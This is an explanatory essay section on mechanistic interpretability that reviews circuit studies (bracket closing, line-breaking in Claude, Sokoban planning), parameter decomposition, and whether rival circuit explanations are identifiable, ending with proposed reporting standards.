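Researchers have isolated at least three computations that go beyond plain sums. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how small models trained at OpenAI close strings and brackets in computer code. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning algorithm in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Each result falls short of vluzko's criteria in a different way:

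| Study | Language model? | Trained to be easy to take apart? | Closest thing to changing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes, but small | Yes | Predicting mistakes on altered prompts |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Yes | No | Swapping one character count for another |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | No | No | Strengthening the weights that extend a plan |

### Closing strings and brackets

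Ordinary transformers are *dense*, meaning nearly all their weights are non-zero. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each task while everything else stayed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

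In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only nine connections. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the last token. A table of the answers would have two entries, so by description length this is hardly a computation. Finding the right mark among the earlier tokens is the more substantial part.

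Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head applies a threshold to that average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (the numbers here are invented). A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens averages 0.10, and a nested list with two averages 0.20, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens also averages 0.10, so the model would likely close it with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would raise the average, so the model would likely close the list with two brackets instead of one.

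Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and the model made both predicted mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may average too. The predictions were good, but the tests changed the prompt rather than the algorithm. The short description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that belong to the circuit.

The larger problem is that the training method forced these models to be simple. Their circuits show that a language model can consist of small separable parts, but they aren't evidence that ordinary models do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of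 the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to get around this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The same method worked less well on the signal for ending a line with a colon.

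### Counting characters in a line

Many documents have lines of limited width. A language model receives tokens without their lengths, so to break lines in the right place it has to count the characters so far, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In the main example of Gurnee and colleagues, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including a space and a full stop, but only eight remain, so it doesn't fit.

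Claude does this in three stages:

1. Several attention heads in the first two layers add up token lengths. The result lies on a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace, with each count from 1 to 150 at its own point. The model represents the line width on a similar curve.
2. *Boundary heads* rotate one curve against the other, so that the two line up when the count is slightly below the width. Each head does this at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they give the number of characters left.
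3. Late layers represent the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't.

This is still arithmetic of a kind, but on quantities that the prompt never mentions.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace seriously harmed the model's performance only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the activations for the count of 42 with the average activations for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Changing the number of characters left had a similar effect.

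They predicted one failure from how the heads behave elsewhere. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place to start counting from, and some of the counting heads attend to them instead of to the previous line break. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break even though the line's length stayed the same, so other content in the text can interfere with the counter. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly symbols used in code.

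Nobody changed the algorithm itself. An edit could shift the boundary heads' rotation by five characters, which should make Claude break every line about five characters early while its count stays correct. The edit would have to change all of the several sets of boundary heads. It is also unknown how Claude combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

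The same curve may matter less in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix-shaped representation of the count at layer 5 had little effect on line-breaking for counts in the normal range of 20 to 150, but did more harm as lines got wider. Within that range, the model may have another copy of the count or another method.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Solving a puzzle requires search, a much harder kind of task than addition.

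Taufeeque and colleagues studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone. It has 96 *channels*, each a grid of activations matching the board, and they found that 59 of them hold planned paths. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means a box there will go right.

Small sets of weights called *kernels* extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time, by copying activation from each square to the next. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can replace it. Where two routes compete for a square, each direction suppresses the others and only the strongest remains.

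Clearing the path channels' memory between moves cut the share of puzzles solved by 58%. Clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 11%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41%, so the difference isn't only due to there being more path channels. The researchers could steer the network to a different move in 86% of cases by rewriting the channels for box movements.

They also changed the algorithm. When they removed the kernels that let "down" and "right" suppress each other, the network kept both routes active instead of choosing one. On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 boards used in training, they saw that paths faded before they reached their destination. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let the network solve a zigzag puzzle at sizes up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of another puzzle. (The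 main text gives a factor of 1.4 for that board, but the appendix credits 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

This is closer to a counterfactual edit than anything in the other two studies, though not a perfect one. The researchers also tried strengthening other sets of weights, which worked less well, so they found the successful edit partly by searching. For large boards, they had to replace the network's output layer with a small classifier that predicts its moves, because the original layer fits only one board size.

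The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but according to the researchers, this is only because it finishes planning the shorter route first. In a further test, they gave it two partly planned routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each with two squares missing. It took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter one.

Four other networks trained in the same way developed similar channels and kernels. But 21 of the 96 channels in the main network have no clear meaning, and the account doesn't predict when the network will switch from one box to another. Since the network does only one job, and most of its channels take part in it, the researchers also had little need to separate a planner from anything else. The study shows that ordinary training can produce a search algorithm that people can partly read. It doesn't show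 whether a language model contains one that researchers could separate from its other abilities.

### When do two mechanisms count as two modules?

vluzko asks for ten modules, so someone has to decide what counts as one. The field offers little help, because interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. Three rules would settle most cases.

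*Modules must compute different functions.* The recurrent network that learned separate adders for *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* has two parts that compute the same function. If copies counted separately, ten adders would meet vluzko's requirement. Backup heads that take over when the main heads fail shouldn't count as additional modules either.

*It must be possible to change one module while the other still does its own job.* Llama uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays and hours, so it has one adder, not three. A module's job here is to produce its own output, not the model's final answer. Removing either Claude's character counter or its boundary heads ruins its line breaks, so testing the final answer can't distinguish them. A researcher could instead change the rotation in the boundary heads and check that the count is still right, then change the count and check that the heads still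 compare it correctly with the line width.

*A count of modules can't include both a module and its parts.* Llama's adder contains groups of neurons for six different circles, each used to calculate a remainder. We could count the adder as one module or the six remainder calculators as six, but we couldn't count all seven.

Under these rules, the line-breaking mechanism might count as three modules: a character counter, a detector for the end of the line, and a part that decides whether the next word fits. Claude seems to measure line width with a similar counting method and some of the same heads, so the width measurement probably shouldn't count as a fourth. But someone could equally call the entire mechanism one module. A total of ten therefore means little unless researchers choose the level of detail before counting.

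### Why a proof that no others exist must cover the whole network

vluzko would also accept one module with a proof that there are no others. Finding ten modules takes ten successful searches, but no number of failed searches can prove that nothing remains. If researchers explained 99% of Llama's weights, the remaining 80 million would still have room for more than 200 parts the size of its adder. A module might also do nothing on any of the test prompts and become active only on rare inputs.

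A proof that a model has exactly one module would therefore have to assign every weight to the known module, or show that the weight performs no separate computation on any relevant input. It would also have to show that the known module does not contain a second one. The claim is probably false for a large language model, since one that can add, translate and write code is unlikely to have only one module, if it has any.

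This kind of proof is possible for a very simple network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI models wrote the weights of networks that play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. Two models then studied the weights of one such network without running it, and neither found any connection to the bricks. So that network can't contain a module for aiming at particular bricks. Another model translated the network into ordinary code that matched it in every game state. However, only 4% of the network's weights had been set, and they implemented a strategy that an AI model had designed. A network that learned the game by training used nearly all its weights.

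### Splitting all the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to do something similar for trained networks. It splits the weights into simple parts that add up to the original network, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

The first version, *attribution-based* parameter decomposition, was impractical for large networks because each part was as large as the full set of weights. It used attributions, which estimate each part's influence on the output, to select the parts each input needed. The *stochastic* version uses much smaller parts and removes random amounts of those that seem unnecessary, to test whether they are. Researchers applied both versions mainly to toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third version, in which an adversary searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

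The method writes each weight matrix *W* as

*W* = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ + Δ.

Each part reads how far the incoming activations point along one direction, *v*ᵢ, and writes a corresponding amount of another direction, *u*ᵢ. Δ is whatever the parts fail to cover. A second network estimates how much each part matters at each token, as a number *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by some number between *g*ᵢ and 1. A part with *g*ᵢ = 1 always stays, and a part with *g*ᵢ = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Training minimises the weighted sum of five quantities:

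- the change in the model's output under the adversary's removals
- the change under random removals
- the number of parts needed at each token
- an extra penalty for parts that many inputs need, which encourages them to split into simpler ones
- the size of Δ.

The model must still work when the unneeded parts are removed in any combination, not only when they are all removed at once. Otherwise, someone could invent a separate part for every training example that gives the right output for that example alone. Those parts would form a lookup table, reproducing the model's behaviour perfectly on those examples without explaining how the model works. Allowing any combination rules this out, because leaving in the part for one example would disturb the others. It also means that explanations can be added together, which any count of a whole network's modules would depend on. If one set of parts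 explains one input and a second set explains another, the two sets combined should still work on both.

The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of OPT 66B. They did not decompose the matrix that converts between tokens and activations, which contains more than half of those parameters. The rest split into about 10,000 active parts, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts in place (lower loss is better). The last column shows how much of the original training would have given the same loss.

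| What remains | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed parts | 2.94 | 12% |

So the parts of the model that supposedly aren't needed still affect its output a fair amount. When the adversary had 20 steps to search for harmful removals, it changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83. With 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, which means the output was completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that requiring full resistance to the adversary may be too strict, because the adversary can exploit random noise in parts that are otherwise idle. They don't know how much resistance is enough, and until that is known, the method can't prove that nothing is missing.

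Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't give the number of modules, because most of the parts are too small to be modules. A lenient search found 14 parts relevant to how the model closes an angle bracket in a short formula, but this circuit failed completely against the adversary. A stricter search on a closely related prediction found 162. The researchers' method for grouping parts into larger components has a setting that trades the number of groups against their complexity, so the total depends on that setting. Their graphs show which parts influence which, but not the full calculation that leads from one to the next.

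They did change one part by hand and get the behaviour they wanted. The part is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its output direction with one that favours the letter "o", and the model then tended to write surprised faces, ":o". They chose an easy case, and a conventional method that trained a small adjustment on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. Because the edit replaced the part's output, it shows that the part recognises emoticons but not how the model normally decides which face to write.

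*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the approach can be useful without decomposing a full model, and tries to recover only chosen mechanisms. Decomposing the most advanced language models would require scaling the method up by several orders of magnitude, so recovering mechanisms one at a time is the more realistic way to reach vluzko's ten modules, but it can't show that a model has no other modules.

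## Would two competent analyses find the same module?

Two competing candidates for the same module can both pass most of the tests described so far. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria.

A network with four neurons is enough to show how this can fail. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. The neurons compute

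*n*₁ = ReLU(*x* + *y*), *n*₂ = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), *n*₃ = ReLU(*x* − *y*), *n*₄ = ReLU(*y* − *x*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then adds up ½*n*₁ − *n*₂ + ½*n*₃ + ½*n*₄ and answers 1 if the total is above 0.2.

| *x*, *y* | From *n*₁ and *n*₂ | From *n*₃ and *n*₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
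| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One analyst keeps *n*₁ and *n*₂, sets the other two neurons to zero, and finds that the network still gets every answer right. She reports that the network checks whether at least one input is on and then rules out the case where both are. Another analyst keeps only *n*₃ and *n*₄, and the network again gets every answer right. He reports that it detects *x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*. The two circuits share no neurons, and removing any neuron from either circuit breaks it. A third analyst removes one neuron at a time from the full network and finds that only *n*₂ matters.

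Both circuits would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, since the network works without either of them. But analysts who agree on which neurons are in a circuit can still disagree about what those neurons do. *n*₁ could stand for "at least one input is on", or it could count the inputs that are on, since it reaches 2 when both are. If the first circuit runs alone, these two readings predict the same answer after every swap of *n*₁'s or *n*₂'s value between inputs.

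In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR and listed every candidate explanation, which is feasible only for tiny networks. They found 85 circuits that reproduce the behaviour of an XOR network. They also started from algorithms and searched the network for places that could hold the algorithms' variables, which gave 159 mappings that passed. Larger networks had more explanations.

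The counts don't show how different the explanations are, because two circuits that differ in a single connection count separately. But Méloux and colleagues say that many of the explanations are incompatible and that some describe different algorithms. It isn't clear whether this problem would be better or worse in a large language model. Such a model has more room for alternative explanations, but it also has to do many tasks with the same weights, which could rule out some of those explanations.

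*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that examined how small networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

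### How much depends on the analyst's choices?

In the four-neuron network, the first circuit is 100% accurate if the analyst sets the other two neurons to zero. If she sets them to their average values instead, together they add ¼ to every total, so the totals become ¼ and ¾. Both are above the 0.2 threshold, so the network always outputs 1 and the circuit's accuracy falls to 50%.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores for real circuits were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

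Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was the names task. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. The last column of the table shows how often two analyses would still disagree if everyone made the same choice in that row:

| Choice | Options | Remaining disagreement |
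|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the removed activations | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective of the search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts that supply replacements | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven search objectives crashed every time. The others gave 15,840 combinations of choices, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement said whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale measured disagreement by the *flip rate*, the probability that two different analyses give different statements:

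*F* = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of analyses and *n*_c is the number that give statement *c*. If three analysts say "early" and one says "late", three of the six possible pairs disagree, so *F* is 0.5.

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, made in 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, made in 28%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both.

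The headline figure probably overstates how much competent analysts would disagree. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a third of them had only 10. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% and was generally higher for larger circuits, and few researchers would publish a circuit that gets half the examples wrong. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers they pointed to, the flip rate fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38%, so the searches were finding real structure in the model.

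But 27% understates the disagreement in another way. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, and so did every random circuit of that size, so agreement among the largest circuits means very little. For circuits of equal size with 10 to 2,000 connections, the full statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs.

If the circuits were different samples of one underlying mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 60% of the prompts, almost exactly the rate their accuracies would produce by chance. Even among the larger and more accurate circuits, the prompts one circuit got wrong were largely unrelated to those another got wrong.

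The study covers one model and one task. The task may be an unusually bad case, since GPT-2 small has backup heads for it. Mahale plans to replicate the study on Pythia-160m, a model from another family.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search introduces another choice, the reversible map *φ* that the researcher applies to the activations before a swap and undoes with *φ*⁻¹ afterwards. Usually *φ* is a rotation, so the variable has to lie in a flat subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if *φ* can be any reversible map, every algorithm that solves the task fits every network that solves it. Their proof has five assumptions:

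- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are plausible for a language model, at least approximately. The result also covers only swaps of values that can arise from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally make.

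Roughly, the proof works because *φ* can act as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activations, *φ* can map those activations to the algorithm's variables, each in separate coordinates. After a swap, *φ*⁻¹ can produce activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. For example, there are two ways to find the month six months after August. One adds 6 to 8 and subtracts 12. The other subtracts 12 − 6 = 6 from 8, because going forward six months is the same as going back six. With no limit on *φ*, both would fit Llama perfectly on the questions it gets right.

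The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on new examples. In the names task, they looked for a variable that records which of the two names is repeated. The four Pythia models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task. Yet the flexible maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size while the models' weights were still random. A model with random weights doesn't contain an algorithm for finding the right name, so the map must have supplied it.

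For the largest model, they repeated the test at several points in training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The most complex map scored nearly 100% before, at and after this point. A linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training. We can therefore learn something about the model from the linear map's score, but almost nothing from the most complex map's.

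The permitted map is therefore part of the claim. "The network implements algorithm *A*" is incomplete without a qualifier such as "under a rotation, with the variable in eight dimensions". Feucht and colleagues' claim about Llama's adder has this form, and their swaps between months and plain sums make it unlikely that the map merely memorised the right outputs.

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. In one of their experiments, a small network compared two pairs of inputs, and an algorithm that begins by copying the first input never scored much above 50%, even with a flexible map. They attribute this to the size of the map. However, overfitting to particular prompts can't explain the results on the names task, because those maps also worked on new prompts.

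Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This avoids the theorem, but growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear search could miss a module that uses that information. In the same small network, two of the algorithms' variables appeared hard to find by the third layer with linear maps, while flexible maps found them in every layer. Flexible maps also scored over 80% on an untrained version of the network, so it's hard to say which result to believe.

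A third option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity, as in the surprise accounting described earlier. Researchers had the same argument about complex probes and proposed limits on memorisation and penalties for description length, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it. A simpler precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the map does nearly as well there, the result is not evidence about what the model learned.

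### Can several explanations be acceptable?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that it doesn't matter much if two analyses find different modules. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it predicts what the network will do and what will happen when someone intervenes on it, and several explanations can meet that standard. They suggest that the dispute between Makelov's team and Wu's team over dormant pathways is resolved once each side states its goal. A direction that works through a dormant pathway is acceptable if the goal is to control the output, but not if the goal is to describe how the model normally gets its answers.

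Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also think that the best explanation depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model may need only a rough account, while someone who wants guarantees about its behaviour needs a precise one. That is a good reason to accept compatible explanations at different levels of detail, such as "Llama adds the numbers" and "28 neurons write the total on six circles", but accepting explanations that contradict each other is harder to defend.

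The pragmatic view works well enough for prediction within the tested range. In the four-neuron network, either circuit predicts the answer to all four tested inputs. But the circuits disagree when *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. The first circuit's total is −½, so it answers 0, as the full network does. The second circuit's total is ½, so it answers 1. A pragmatist can fairly reply that the second explanation has now failed and should be dropped, but explanations that look equally good today may still differ on inputs nobody has tried.

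Removing a capability is a harder case. Suppose someone tries to stop the network from computing XOR by deleting *n*₁ and *n*₂. It still answers all four inputs correctly, as it does if they delete *n*₃ and *n*₄ instead. Neither explanation is enough to show how to remove the capability, although each correctly describes a circuit that can do the task. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with Llama's adder, because the model still answers many month questions correctly without it.

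Strictly speaking, removing an ability requires a complete list of the parts that can perform it, so a single correct explanation isn't enough. It may be possible to avoid the list by destroying information that all the alternatives need, such as the offset in a month question, but this would also damage every other ability that depends on that information.

Legal explanations need a single answer for a different reason. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision's main elements. If two incompatible explanations both pass the tests, a company can choose the one that makes it look better.

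vluzko's question is less demanding, since a second circuit for the same task wouldn't disqualify the first. Only the alternative route, a proof that there are no other modules, depends on ruling out rivals.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a criterion that might help us choose between rival explanations. It is called *explanatory* faithfulness, and it is stricter than *behavioural* faithfulness, which compares only outputs. An explanation is faithful in the stricter sense to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations on a stated range of inputs. In the four-neuron network, each circuit accounts for only half of the hidden layer, so neither is fully faithful in this sense, though an account of all four neurons would be.

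This improves on comparing outputs, but it has two weaknesses. First, an exact copy of the network matches every activation and explains nothing, so the criterion has to be combined with a demand for brevity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make. Second, an explanation in terms of months and totals doesn't come with activations, so someone has to translate between the two. If the translation can be as complex as they like, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies again, so the strictness of explanatory faithfulness depends on which translations are allowed.

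Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe there is a real explanation to be found inside the network. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. In their version, it would be a miracle if networks made good predictions on new data without internal structure that corresponds to the world. This is a decent argument that there is something to explain, but a much weaker argument that only one explanation is right, since the four-neuron network computes XOR perfectly and still has two circuits for it.

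### Proposed reporting standards

If the criteria don't select a single explanation, researchers can at least say what their choice rests on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule borrowed from economics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the assumptions that justify the claim. They ask authors to:

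1. say in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only association
2. name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For Llama's adder, the list might start with the assumption that the 28 neurons do all the addition, which the ablations already contradict. It might also include the assumptions that the swaps don't activate a dormant pathway, which the swaps between tasks support, and that the result lies in a flat subspace. The list would show readers that the claim "Llama uses these neurons to add" doesn't depend on the first assumption, while "these neurons are Llama's adder" does and so needs a qualification.

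Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness as evidence of a cause without saying what else would have to be true, and three did so partially. Lin chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the figures aren't estimates for the field. Some of the coding seems harsh. The coder marked Wang and colleagues' study of the names circuit as having no test that could have proved it wrong, although they searched for ways to break the circuit and reported that the circuit failed.

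In a second audit, two coders checked 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section. This adds very little, because the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Still, the proposal doesn't depend on the counts, since a reader can't assess a causal claim without knowing its assumptions. The more serious worry, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs that nobody reads.

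Lan and colleagues want guidelines that an outside auditor could apply, and they want researchers to develop them on a shared platform that also collects replications and negative results. They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by proposing minimal ones that anyone can challenge and revise. Their example is a ten-item checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. Its items include evidence of sufficiency and necessity, and comparisons with null baselines such as random circuits.

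They tried the checklist on a toy write-up of the names circuit. The write-up passed eight items and failed two, which were repeating the analysis with different random seeds and exploring ties in the pruning. Pruning deletes the least important component again and again until only the circuit remains. When two components are equally unimportant, the choice of which to delete first can change the final circuit. These two items bear most directly on whether a second analyst would get the same result, and a paper could easily omit them and still look thorough.

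The checklist tool uses a language model to check whether the write-up contains evidence for each item. Because it doesn't check the experiment itself, a fluent account of a bad experiment could pass.

Mahale proposes measuring agreement. Whoever files a claim would list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, run every combination, and report what share of them support the most common statement. The names circuit reached 41%, well below the 80%, 90% or 95% that a regulator might require. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which choices are correct. However, the rule makes vague claims easier to pass. The coarsest statement in the study had only two possible versions, and the more common one reached 73%. A company could reach 100% by stating that the behaviour depends on some of the model's layers, so a regulator would also have to set a minimum level of detail.
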